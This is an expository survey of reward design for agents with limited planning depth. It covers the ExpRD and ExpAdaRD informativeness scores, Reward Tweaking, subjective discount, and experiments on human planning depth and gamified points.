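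Sparse Sampling randomly samples only a few outcomes of each action, so its estimates are noisy, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each is independently estimated at 1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0. This error arises at every level of the search, and a leaf evaluation changes only the last level.

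UCT, a method that game programs use, simulates complete lines of play and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. Its early simulations include many bad moves, which lower its estimates of good actions because it averages over all the simulations.

Sorg and colleagues tested both planners in five-by-five mazes with eight pits. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and returned to the start if it fell into a pit. PGRD adjusted either a free reward for every move or a potential for every cell. Free rewards worked better with both planners, and the agents came close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested.

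With optimal values at the leaves, Sparse Sampling did better at depth 1 than at depth 3. The leaf values already accounted for all future reward, so searching deeper only added noise. For UCT at depth 5, leaf values found by PGRD worked better than the optimal ones. The optimal value function is therefore the ideal potential for a planner that calculates its averages exactly, but not always for one that estimates them by sampling.

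### Compensating for a low discount factor

A similar approach can help agents that discount the future too heavily. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) considers tasks of known length in which the designer cares about the undiscounted total reward. Many learning algorithms become unstable without discounting, so practitioners train them with a discount factor below 1. Discounting doesn't change which behaviour is best as long as the factor is above some critical value. In the corridor, that value is about 0.316 for an agent in cell 3, and with a lower factor the agent takes the left exit.

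Tessler and Mannor keep the low discount factor and learn new rewards to go with it. Their method compares pairs of episode segments from the agent's own experience. Let G_i and G_j be the discounted sums of the new rewards on two segments, where segment i has the higher total under the original reward. Training adjusts the new rewards to increase

$$\frac{e^{G_i}}{e^{G_i}+e^{G_j}},$$

which is close to 1 if the new rewards clearly rank segment i above segment j. The agent learns its behaviour from the new rewards at the same time.

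The paper proves that suitable rewards exist for any discount factor γ above 0. One proof divides the reward at step t by γ^t, which cancels the discounting. These rewards would be hard to use in practice. With γ = 0.9, the reward at step 100 would be almost 38,000 times its original size, which would probably make learning unstable again. Another proof adds part of the optimal future value to each reward, much as Cheng and colleagues' method does with a perfect heuristic.

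With a discount factor of 0, no rewards can rank all episodes correctly, since the agent counts only the first reward and some episodes differ only later. But to act well, an agent only has to prefer the right action at each step, and the ideal potential makes this possible even at depth 1.

Tessler and Mannor tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The table shows the average total reward over five training runs. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ).

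| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Original reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | none | 1,474 | 1,331 |

The learned reward helped most at 0.97, where it more than tripled the score. It didn't help at 1, where the problem is instability rather than short-sightedness.

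A designer who can choose the discount factor has less to gain from learning a reward. The best average was 3,190 with the original reward and 3,405 with a learned one. With five runs each, that difference could be due to chance. Learning the reward also takes much more computation, although it doesn't need more experience. The method is most useful when the designer can't use a discount factor near 0.99.

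### The cost of finding a better reward

Finding a reward takes computation that could be used for deeper planning instead. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore gave agents the same processor time per decision. Some used all of it to plan with the designer's reward. Others used part of it to improve their own reward, which left less time for planning.

In a foraging world with planning depths from 3 to 11, agents that learned a reward did better than agents with the designer's reward when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, agents with the designer's reward did better, and at depth 11 they acted optimally. The threshold depends on the hardware and the task.

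The board game Othello is too large for an agent to search completely. Learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the setting that used the most computation, but agents that learned a reward still played better given the same amount of time. All the agents faced the same fixed opponent, so some of the learned rewards' advantage may be specific to that opponent.

Learning a reward didn't always help. In a simulated taxi task, an agent that learned which reward to use in each situation did well with a correct model but poorly when it also had to learn the model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the changing model may have misled the part of the agent that chose the rewards.

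The comparison also leaves out the human work of choosing what the reward can depend on. The recency bonus helped the bird because researchers had recognised that the bird needed to search systematically. If many agents can reuse the same reward, however, the designer only has to find it once.

### Rewards fitted to one agent and one environment

The best reward depends on the agent, the environment and the designer's reward, so a change in any of them may require a search for a new one. In Sorg's fishing task, the best reward switched from favouring one food to favouring the other when the agent's lifetime increased from 25,000 to 26,000 steps. Improving the planner can also make an old reward harmful. For example, a corridor bonus of 3 suits planners of depth 1 and 2, but deeper planners given the same bonus never leave the corridor.

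Some rewards carry over to new environments. Sorg and colleagues' 2010 paper describes two more foraging worlds that the agent can't model accurately. One has a dark room where the agent can't tell two cells apart, and the other has a fan that blows it away from the worm. The researchers rewarded the agent for eating, penalised it for entering places where its model made large errors, and added a small bonus for rarely tried actions.

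In the windy world, the agent averaged 0.0782 worms per step with the weights chosen for the dark room, 0.0806 with the weights chosen for the windy world, and 0.0335 with the designer's reward. In the dark room, both sets of weights did equally well. Avoiding places the agent can't model was useful in both worlds, so the reward didn't need to contain details of either. But both experiments used the same kind of agent, so they don't test whether a reward still works when the agent changes.

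### Do unlimited agents gain anything?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent doesn't benefit from a reward different from the designer's, because it can already maximise the designer's reward. They state this as a claim that boundedly optimal and unbounded agents perform equally well. That can't be true in general, since an agent restricted to depth 0 acts at random whatever its reward.

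The reason given in the paper supports a different claim, that an unbounded agent performs as well with the designer's reward as with the best possible reward. This follows from the paper's definitions, because an unbounded agent can follow any rule that maps histories to actions, so the best such agent already earns as much of the designer's reward as any agent could. The foraging results at depths 8 and 9 illustrate this.

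Unlimited lookahead doesn't by itself make an agent unbounded in this sense. The bird that couldn't see distant worms could plan to any depth, but a different reward still raised its catch from about 2 worms to 14,900.

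## How can a reward be scored for learners with different horizons?

A reward that suits one planning depth can fail at another. A designer who doesn't know how far ahead the learners plan, or who wants one reward for several kinds of learner, therefore has to check the reward at several depths.

Training a learner of each kind on every candidate reward would take too long. Researchers instead look for a score that they can compute from the reward function and that predicts how quickly learners will find the target policy. They call the property this score measures informativeness.

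### Adding up the shortfalls

One such score is part of ExpRD, short for explicable reward design, which Devidze and three co-authors introduced in 2021. A teacher starts with the designer's reward and a target policy that is optimal for it. For each wrong action a in state s, let δ*(s, a) be its optimality gap over the whole future under the designer's reward. For a candidate reward R, let δ_d(s, a) be the same action's gap at planning depth d. If 𝓓 is the set of depths the teacher cares about, the score is

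$$I(R) = -\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{s}\;\sum_{a\ne\pi(s)} \max\big(0,\;\delta^*(s,a)-\delta_d(s,a)\big).$$

Each term is a shortfall, the amount by which the gap at depth d falls below the full gap. If the gap at depth d is at least as large as the full gap, the shortfall is 0. This function is called a hinge. Exceeding the full gap doesn't raise the score, so a very large gap in one state can't make up for a shortfall in another. The best possible score is 0, and ideal potential-based shaping achieves it because it makes every gap equal to the full gap at every depth.

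In every cell of the corridor, the only wrong action is going left. At depth 3, the original rewards leave no shortfall in cells 5, 6 and 7. In cells 2, 3 and 4, neither action leads to a reward within three moves, so the shortfalls equal the full gaps of 1.12, 1.25 and 1.39. In cell 1, the left exit gives a reward of 1 at once, so the gap is −1 instead of 4.31, a shortfall of 5.31. The score is therefore −9.07. The same calculation gives −12.32 at depth 1, −6.44 at depth 5 and 0 at depth 7. Depth 7 is also the smallest depth at which a planner chooses correctly in every cell.

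A score of 0 means that the target action leads in every state at every depth in the set. A score just below 0 is harder to interpret because it could come from many leads that are slightly too small, which do little harm, or from one state where the wrong action looks better at some depth.

The thesis usually uses horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which in its numbering mean planning depths of 2, 5, 9, 17 and 33, so the set does not include a learner that considers only immediate rewards.

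### Limiting the number of rewarded states

Maximising the score alone would tend to put rewards in every state, as in ideal shaping. Devidze also wants people to be able to read and check the rewards, so ExpRD limits how many states can carry one. The teacher chooses a budget of B extra states, and only these and the states that carried a reward originally can have a nonzero reward. No reward may exceed a fixed size.

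The invariance constraint keeps the target policy optimal for an agent with unlimited foresight. Under the new reward, the target action must lead every wrong action in its state by at least the smallest lead it had there under the designer's reward:

$$\delta_\infty(s,a) \;\ge\; \min_{b\ne\pi(s)}\delta^*(s,b).$$

This guarantees that any policy optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the designer's. If the designer's reward has several optimal policies, some may not be optimal under the new one, whereas potential-based shaping keeps them all optimal.

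The constraint also excludes some safe rewards. A bonus of b for each rightward move inside the corridor reduces the target action's lead in cell 7 from 1.9 to 1.9 − 0.9b. With a bonus of 2, the lead is 0.1, so an optimal agent still leaves on the right, but ExpRD rejects the bonus because it reduces the lead. If no reward may exceed 10, ExpRD has to guide corridor agents with penalties instead.

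Once the teacher has fixed the set of rewarded states, finding the best reward is a standard optimisation problem. The gaps are linear in the rewards, so the constraints are linear and the score is concave, and a solver can't get stuck in a local optimum. Choosing the set of states is harder, because the number of possible sets grows very quickly. ExpRD chooses greedily, adding one state at a time. It tries each remaining state, finds the best reward for each choice, and keeps the state that gives the highest score, then repeats this until it has used the budget. Choosing five extra states from 48 takes 230 of these optimisations, compared with 1.7 million for trying every set of five. The teacher can also give some states a bonus in this selection, for example because they look like natural subgoals.

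The corridor shows how strongly the result depends on the depths in the set. Cells 1 and 7 already carry rewards, so they don't use up the budget. The table shows how many other cells need rewards for a perfect score at a single depth:

| Planning depth | Score of original rewards | Extra cells needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.32 | 5 |
| 3 | −9.07 | 1 |
| 5 | −6.44 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

At depth 1, each cell needs its own reward, because nothing else can create a gap there. At depth 5, changing the rewards in cell 1 is enough. At depth 3, the greedy method selects cell 3 and gives both moves from it a penalty of 1.54, along with larger penalties in cell 1. An agent that steps left from cell 4 has to pass through cell 3, and an agent that steps left from cell 3 soon incurs the penalty there again on its way back. Agents that keep going right incur it at most once after entering cell 3. This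 reward suits a depth-3 learner, but a depth-1 learner remains indifferent in cells 2 to 6, because both moves from cell 3 have the same penalty and the other four cells have no rewards.

### What the greedy guarantee assumes

Greedy selection can miss a good combination of states if none of them helps much alone. Devidze proves a limit on how much it can lose. Starting from the best reward without extra states, the greedy set achieves at least a fraction

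$$1-e^{-\rho}$$

of the improvement that the best set of the same size would achieve. The number ρ is at most 1, so the guaranteed fraction is never above 63%. If ρ were 0.1, it would be under 10%.

The value of ρ depends on several assumptions about the score. The proof adds a penalty for large rewards, which gives the score a minimum downward curvature. It also assumes a maximum curvature, limits on how steeply the score changes with each state's rewards, and enough room within the constraints to change the reward of any new state. The hinge score used in the experiments violates the limit on curvature because it has a corner where a shortfall reaches 0. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to that score, and the main evidence for the greedy method is how well it works in the experiments.

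### The Room experiment

The first test environment, Room, is a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The agent has to reach the top right corner and then move right, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0. On each move there is a 10% chance that a different action replaces the chosen one, and the discount factor is 0.95. The learner uses Q-learning, and each episode lasts at most 50 steps.

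Devidze compared the original reward with ideal shaping, several ExpRD rewards and a hand-made reward. For the hand-made reward, Devidze chose the four doorways and the centre of one room, and gave 1 for an optimal action in those places and −1 for any other action there. Another version used the optimal values of the hand-made task as the potential for shaping, so the teacher didn't have to solve the original task. The last three columns of the table show how many episodes the learner needed to reach a given share of the best expected reward, based on learning curves averaged over 40 runs. Performance is always measured by the original reward.

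| Reward | Rewarded states | Score | 25% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Ideal shaping | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Hand-made | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | never | never |
| Shaping from hand-made reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| ExpRD, hand-picked states | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, 3 extra states | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
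| ExpRD, 5 extra states | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |

When ExpRD added rewards in five extra states, the learner reached 95% of the best performance in 822 episodes, 25 times faster than with the original reward. Ideal shaping was much faster still, but it put rewards in all 49 states. ExpRD is therefore a compromise for teachers who need a short list of rewards.

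The agent never learned the target policy from the hand-made reward, probably because it could collect the same bonus repeatedly. If it never slipped, stepping back and forth through a doorway would earn 1 on every second move, for a discounted total of 10.3, which is more than the 10 for finishing the task. ExpRD used the same six states and removed this flaw, but the learner still needed 14,252 episodes to reach 95%. When ExpRD chose the states itself, the learner was 17 times faster with the same number of rewards.

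The rankings by score and by learning speed are similar, which supports using the score, but there are exceptions. The hand-made reward scores better than the original although the learner never learns the target policy from it, so the score is useful only with the invariance constraint. Shaping from the hand-made reward scores slightly worse than ExpRD with five extra states, yet the learner reached 95% almost six times sooner. Two rewards have a perfect score, but the learner needed six times as many episodes with one as with the other.

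For these experiments, Devidze averaged the shortfalls over states and depths, compared them with the smallest full gap in each state, and counted only one wrong action per state. As printed, the formula picks the action with the smallest shortfall, which is the easiest to rule out. Picking the largest would be stricter and would keep the score concave, so the printed formula may contain an error.

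### Does the choice of horizons matter in practice?

In addition to the horizons 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, Devidze tested two other sets in Room, every horizon from 1 to 20 and every horizon from 10 to 20. The rewards were effective with all three sets. They were also effective with six versions of the score, including versions that added up the shortfalls of all wrong actions or replaced the hinge with a straight line or an exponential curve.

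This is consistent with the corridor example, where a reward designed for depth 3 gives a depth-1 learner almost no help. Unlike that learner, Q-learning can eventually learn from rewards at any distance, because it stores value estimates. The Room experiment shows that the score predicts fairly well how fast an ordinary learner learns. It doesn't test learners with a fixed horizon, for which the set of depths could determine whether they learn at all.

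For planners that choose their own best continuation, the safe condition is a positive gap at every depth up to their own. A set of consecutive horizons therefore checks these planners better than a set with large jumps, such as 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, but the consecutive set is complete only if it starts with the immediate reward.

### Finding a key on a line

Greedy selection becomes slow when there are many states, because the number and size of the optimisations both grow. For larger problems, Devidze groups similar states, runs ExpRD on the groups, and gives every state the reward of its group.

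In the test task, the agent moves along a line from 0 to 1. It has to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and carry it to the goal, between 0.9 and 1. Each move covers about 0.075. The agent receives a reward of 10 if it moves right in the goal area while holding the key, and nothing otherwise. ExpRD divided the line into 20 segments, which gives 40 groups because the agent may or may not have the key. The Q-learning agent used a finer division with 200 states.

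Over 40 runs, the agent failed to learn from the original reward, but learned with ideal shaping based on the groups and with ExpRD, even when only five extra groups carried rewards. ExpRD gave a large reward for picking up the key, although its input did not identify this as a subgoal. The results were similar for an agent with 400 states and slightly weaker, over 20 runs, for an agent with a small neural network that received the agent's exact position.

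Devidze proves that grouping states causes little loss if the states in each group have similar rewards and similar probabilities of leading to each other group. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest reward of 10, however, the bound on the loss includes 38,000 times the largest difference in those probabilities, and the differences on the line are large. A move to the right from 0.30 ends between 0.365 and 0.385, in the same segment, but a move from 0.34, also in that segment, ends between 0.405 and 0.425, in the next one. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about this task, and the method worked much better than the theory ensures.

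### Scoring by discount factor

Sowerby and colleagues describe a learner's horizon by its discount factor instead of its planning depth. They score a reward by its subjective discount, the smallest discount factor γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to the environment's own, γ. The original corridor rewards have a subjective discount of about 0.68, below which an agent in cell 1 prefers the left exit.

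They combine this measure with the action gap, the lead of the target action over the next best action. Let Q_γ be the value of an action at discount factor γ if the agent follows the target policy π afterwards. For a chosen γ̃, their program finds the reward R that solves

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \delta\\ \text{subject to}\quad & Q_\gamma(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_\gamma(s,a)+\delta,\\ & Q_{\tilde\gamma}(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_{\tilde\gamma}(s,a)+\delta,\\ & -1\le R\le 1,\end{aligned}$$

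for every state s and wrong action a. The values are weighted sums of the rewards, so this is a linear program. Sowerby and colleagues want γ̃ to be as low as possible, but the lead could then shrink towards 0, so they require it to be at least 0.01.

The same rule gives a sensible answer for the corridor bonus. Any bonus between 1 and 2.11 works at every depth. At a discount factor of 0, the smallest lead is in cell 1 and grows with the bonus, while at 0.9 it is in cell 7 and shrinks as the bonus grows. Both leads are 0.53 at a bonus of 1.53.

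Unlike ExpRD, the program maximises the lead in the worst state, so larger leads elsewhere can't make up for a wrong choice in one state. It needs a target policy and a model of the environment, but no original reward. However, it doesn't limit the number of rewarded states, and it checks only two discount factors, although the definition of the subjective discount covers every value between them.

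Among 5,000 random rewards that led to the target policy in a grid world, those with lower subjective discounts tended to produce faster learning. The lowest subjective discount among them was about 0.55, and the linear program reduced it to almost 0. The best design gave −0.0223 for each step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the lava, compared with the textbook values of −0.04, 1 and −1.

### When a larger lead is only a change of scale

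Sowerby and colleagues' chain of 60 states shows why such measures need care. With an environment discount factor of 0.95, they compared three rewards:

| Reward at the goal | Reward elsewhere | Smallest lead | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0024 | none |
| 0 | −1 | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

The first reward has no subjective discount because its lead is below 0.01 even at a discount of 0.95. Agents learned more slowly from it than from the other two rewards, as expected from the measures.

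But the leads in the second and third rows are larger only because of scale. A penalty of 1 per step adds up to −20 + 20 × 0.95^n for an agent n steps from the goal. The −20 is the same for all actions, so the penalties create exactly the same leads as a goal reward of 20. Adding a goal reward of 1 makes the leads the same as those from a goal reward of 21, which explains the small difference between the last two rows.

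If a Q-learner starts with estimates of 0, multiplying the goal reward by 20 would make all its estimates 20 times as large, so it would make the same choices and learn no faster. Penalties speed up learning because an initial estimate of 0 is then too high. Trying an action lowers its estimate, so untried actions look better and the agent explores them next. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons that explains the size of the effect. With only a goal reward, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states, whereas with penalties it is at most proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The lead and the subjective discount do not depend on an agent's initial estimates or how it explores.

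The measures are more informative for comparing rewards with similar scales. In the same chain, the equal subgoal rewards that slowed learning have a subjective discount of 0.951, no better than the environment's 0.95. The more successful rising rewards lower it to 0.823. The program lowered it further, to 0.213, with a separate reward in every state. Another reward function also had values in every state, but its smallest lead was near 0, and it did much worse.

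### Scoring the learner's next step

The scores so far are the same for a beginner and for a learner that has almost mastered the task. Devidze and colleagues designed ExpAdaRD, an adaptive version of ExpRD, to account for the learner's current policy. They start from the most direct definition of informativeness, which is how good the learner's policy is after one update with reward R. Computing this for every candidate reward would require many updates, so they derive an approximation.

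A learner's performance can be measured as the average advantage of its actions over the states that the target policy visits. The advantage of an action, A_T(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the target policy, minus the value of following the target policy from s. If the target policy is optimal, no advantage is above 0.

The derivation assumes a gradual learner, whose preferences θ(s, a) give it action probabilities π_L(a | s) in proportion to e^θ. Let μ_L(s) and μ_T(s) be how often the learner and the target policy visit state s. One step of policy gradient, with a learning rate of α, changes the preferences by

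$$\Delta\theta(s,a) = \alpha\,\mu_L(s)\,\pi_L(a|s)\,A_{L,h}(s,a),$$

where A_{L,h}(s, a) is how much more new reward action a brings than the learner's average action, over a horizon of h. A small rise in θ(s, a) in turn improves the learner's performance at a rate of

$$\mu_T(s)\,\pi_L(a|s)\,\big[A_T(s,a)-\bar A_T(s)\big],$$

where Ā_T(s) is the average advantage of the learner's actions in that state. Multiplying the two expressions, adding up over states and actions, and dropping the constant α gives the score:

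$$I_h(R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_L(s)\,\mu_T(s)\,\pi_L(a|s)^2\,\big[A_T(s,a)-\bar A_T(s)\big]\,A_{L,h}(s,a).$$

A reward scores well if it is above average for actions that are better than the learner's average. This score is an approximation and is reliable only for small updates, because it assumes that the effect of each preference stays constant during the update.

In practice, Devidze and colleagues use h = 1 and replace the last factor with R(s, a) − R̄(s), where R̄(s) is the average immediate reward of the learner's actions in s. This uses only immediate rewards, so d = 1, although h = 1 would include a second reward under their general definition. The simpler form avoids calculating several steps of reward for each candidate. Devidze also says that small horizons give stronger signals, and suggests summing the scores for several horizons if the learners differ, but the experiments don't include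 this sum.

### Where the adaptive score puts its weight

Consider a state with two actions, in which the learner picks the right one with probability p. If Δ is the target action's lead in advantage and r its lead in immediate reward, the state contributes

$$2\,\mu_L(s)\,\mu_T(s)\,p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta\,r.$$

The weight is highest when the learner is undecided. At p = 0.99 it is over 600 times smaller, as expected, because the learner has little left to learn there. But the weight is just as small at p = 0.01, when the learner almost always makes the wrong choice, because one gradient step barely changes a strong habit in this kind of learner and the score covers only one step. The weight is also 0 in states that the target policy never visits, so for a corridor agent that starts in cell 3, the rewards in cells 1 and 2 have no effect on the score.

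These weights don't matter if every state has its own reward and the only constraint is a maximum size. In that case, the best reward is the largest allowed for actions that are better than the learner's average and the smallest allowed for the others. The weights matter when several states share a reward, because the states where the learner is undecided then determine the shared reward. That reward may do little to correct a strong bad habit, even if the habit is the main obstacle to good performance.

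Devidze and colleagues prove that the adaptive method works for a greedy learner with d = 1, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The method needs a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions. For example, suppose four actions have advantages of 0, −1, −3 and −6, and the learner starts by choosing among them at random. The average advantage is −2.5, so the teacher rewards the first two actions, which are above average, and penalises the others. The learner then chooses between the first two, the average rises to −0.5, and the teacher rewards only the first. The learner therefore needs only two rounds to settle on the best action, provided the actions penalised in the first round keep their low rewards.

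In each state, the learner ends up choosing the action with the highest advantage, assuming the target policy chooses all later actions. The target policy therefore doesn't have to be optimal, as long as choosing the highest-advantage action in every state gives a nearly optimal policy.

However, this theorem doesn't show that adapting the reward speeds up learning. In the same setting, the teacher could give the highest reward to the best action in every state and the lowest to all others. The greedy learner would then adopt the right policy in one round, without any adaptation. Any advantage of adaptation must come from gradual learning or from limits on the rewards, and the theorem includes neither.

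### Adaptive rewards in practice

The experiments include both limits. Devidze and colleagues returned to Room, with a 5% chance of a random action and episodes of 30 steps. The learner used REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that updates the policy after complete episodes. To keep the rewards readable, the researchers divided the grid into nine blocks plus the goal and allowed one reward per action in each region. The teacher therefore had 40 numbers to choose instead of 196. A constraint similar to ExpRD's kept the target policy optimal.

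The experiments compared ExpAdaRD with the original reward, with ExpRD, and with a reward that satisfied the constraints but didn't maximise any score. In one condition, the learner began by choosing actions at random. In another, there were five kinds of learner, each with a 50% chance of a wrong action at certain doorways. Averaged over 40 runs, ExpAdaRD led to the fastest learning in both conditions, and its advantage was larger with the five kinds of learner.

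The second environment was a chain version of the key task. A small decision tree set the rewards based on whether the agent had the key and whether it was at the key or the goal. The five varied learners had a 70% chance of taking a wrong action in various states. ExpAdaRD again did better than the alternatives over 30 runs.

If adaptation helps, we'd expect a larger advantage for varied learners, since a fixed reward can't respond to their different mistakes. But ExpAdaRD and ExpRD also use different scores, so the advantage may not come from adaptation alone. The researchers could have separated the two effects by using the new score to design a reward for each learner's initial policy and then leaving that reward unchanged. The initial habits were also moderate, so the experiments don't test the very strong habits to which the score gives least weight.

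Some of the reward updates may be unnecessary. In the main experiments, the learner updated its policy every two episodes and the teacher updated the reward every five. In the thesis, waiting 100 or 1,000 episodes between reward updates reduced the variation in results without changing overall performance. Over 200,000 episodes of training, updating every 1,000 episodes requires 200 optimisations instead of 40,000. Devidze and colleagues also warn that changing rewards could make learning unstable, and they have no theory of when this happens.

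### What the teacher has to know

All three methods need a target policy, a list of states and the transition probabilities. ExpRD also needs the optimality gap of every action under the designer's reward, so the teacher must have already solved the task. Approximate gaps can replace exact ones, but the invariance guarantee is then only as good as the approximation. ExpAdaRD accepts an imperfect target policy but also needs the learner's current policy, which is easy to get from a program that stores its preferences in a table and much harder to get from a person.

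As with ideal shaping, a teacher who knows this much may not need to train a program. The methods make more sense for human pupils, or when someone wants to check a reward before using it. For agents without a teacher, Devidze's thesis includes a third method, ExploRS, in which the agent learns its own reward and adds bonuses for exploration. ExploRS requires no target policy, but it doesn't produce the readable rewards that motivate the other two methods.

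The tests use small tasks, with 49 states in Room and 40 groups on the line. Devidze and colleagues name tasks with continuous states and actions as the next step, and suggest handling them by grouping states. Finding suitable groups will probably be the main difficulty. On the line, a person could see that equal segments would work, and the remaining calculation was small. In a task where nobody knows which states are alike, the teacher would have to learn the groups as well as the rewards.

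## Do rewards designed for limited planners help people?

In most of the experiments described so far, the learners were programs whose settings the researchers could choose. A person's planning depth is unknown and may change from one problem to the next, so a designer of rewards for people first needs some idea of how far ahead those people plan.

### Measuring how far ahead people plan

Researchers can't observe planning directly. As *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* points out, many strategies can lead to the same decision, and people's reports of their own thinking can be incomplete or wrong. Researchers can instead fit a model of the planning process to a person's choices and use it to estimate how many steps ahead the person plans.

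*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) did this with four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board, the game that Chen and colleagues later gave to language models. Its model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces. It then builds a search tree by repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and drops low-scoring branches. To make human-like mistakes, the model adds noise to the scores and leaves out some patterns at random. The planning depth is the length of the best line in the finished tree, counting both players' moves.

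In games among 40 people, the fitted model predicted 40.8% of moves exactly, on a board with up to 36 free squares. When ten players considered their options under an eye tracker, the squares they looked at correlated with the squares the model searched, at 0.54 on average.

Another 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move over the experiment. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth rose by nearly one move over their first 100 games.

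The evidence that planning depth increases with practice is stronger than the evidence for any particular depth. The model fits best with a depth of 4 to 6, which is more than players report and more than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model often keeps searching after its decision is settled, which people tend not to do. The estimates fell when they added a rule for stopping early, but they couldn't tell from players' choices alone how early people stop.

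Deeper planning doesn't guarantee better play either. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned further ahead but played no better, possibly because they also overlooked more patterns.

### Plans that begin with a loss

People think some options through further than others. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 people a puzzle with six states and two possible moves from each. Each move had a fixed payoff, which was a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a larger loss. The larger loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group. After learning the puzzle's layout, participants started in a random state and had to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves.

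From one of the states, a participant with three moves could earn −20, +20 and −20, for a total of −20. Another route began with the large loss and continued with −20 and +140. For the group whose large loss was 140, this route also totaled −20, so avoiding it did not lower the total. For the group whose large loss was 70, the route totaled +50.

Huys and colleagues compared several models of how people made these choices. A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of choices. Other models stop searching with some probability k after each move and count nothing beyond that point:

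$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + (1-k)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The important step was to let k, the probability that someone stops looking ahead, be higher after a large loss than after other moves. If someone never stops after other moves, they value the route that starts with a loss of 70 at −70 + 120(1 − k). This is better than −20 only if k after the loss is below about 0.58. If k is higher, they miss the later gain of 120.

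The best model, which also included an attraction to states that had usually brought rewards, predicted 91% of choices. The fitted probability of stopping was higher after large losses for 40 of the 46 participants. It was similar in all three groups, although stopping was harmless in one group and cost money in the other two. Huys and colleagues conclude that people stop by reflex, without weighing whether it pays.

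People might instead follow such plans to the end and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Participants treated the largest loss as about 1.4 times as bad as an equal gain was good. But adding this difference to the best model didn't improve it enough to justify the extra parameters, and the models still needed a separate tendency to stop at losses.

A person who encounters a large penalty while planning may never consider the steps after it. A designer who uses penalties to guide people should take this into account, for example when using ExpRD, which can produce large penalties.

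### Why a fixed depth is only an approximation

In Huys and colleagues' models, planning depth varies, partly by chance and partly with what the path contains. Someone who has a 25% chance of stopping after each move counts four rewards on average, but one time in ten they count more than eight.

People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* sorted problems into eight groups that needed planning depths of 1 to 8, then compared the start of each participant's solution with the choices of planners of different depths. In each group, the planner that most often fitted best had the minimum depth the problems required.

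How far ahead people plan also depends on how familiar they are with the game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* treats van Opheusden and colleagues' model, which has a depth of about five, as a model of experts. The paper proposes a simpler model, which searches less deeply, for people playing a game for the first time.

A measured planning depth of 4 therefore describes a person with a certain amount of practice on a certain kind of problem. A reward designed for that depth may fail when the person gets more practice, has less time or encounters a loss along the way.

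### Points computed from optimal values

Shaping with the optimal values as the potential avoids this difficulty because it works for planners of depth 1 or more. *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2016) proposed using it to award points to people. *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (Lieder, Chen, Krueger and Griffiths, 2019) tested the idea more fully.

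For their first experiment, they turned Huys and colleagues' puzzle into a game in which players fly a plane between six cities. Each flight makes a profit or a loss, and the round then has a one in six chance of ending, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 5/6. To find the best route, players must look four flights ahead, past a large loss.

The researchers calculated the optimal value of each city and added the resulting shaping reward to the displayed profit of each flight. They also added the same constant to every flight, which didn't affect which route was best. Participants saw only the totals, but the researchers scored them by the original profits. A second group saw rewards shaped with a rougher potential, the distance to the most profitable city. A third saw a hand-made bonus of 50 for every flight that brought them closer to that city, and a control group saw the original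 profits.

The analysis included 186 of the 200 recruits. The median player lost 18.75 points per round with the original profits and gained 5 with ideal shaping. The rougher potential also helped, but less, and the hand-made bonus made no detectable difference.

That bonus was a weak baseline because it was too large and players lost nothing for flying away from the city. Together, these flaws made a bad shortcut the best route in the modified game. The bonus of 3 in the corridor has the same defect. The experiment shows that a badly chosen bonus can be useless, but a hand-made bonus of the right size might have worked as well as ideal shaping.

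The second experiment, with 316 participants in the analysis, tested how to display the points. Profits were now shown in dollars and the extra rewards as stars. For example, one flight on the best route lost $7 and earned 7.9 stars, while another made $14 and lost 13.1 stars. Both therefore totaled 0.9, as the theory requires of every optimal flight.

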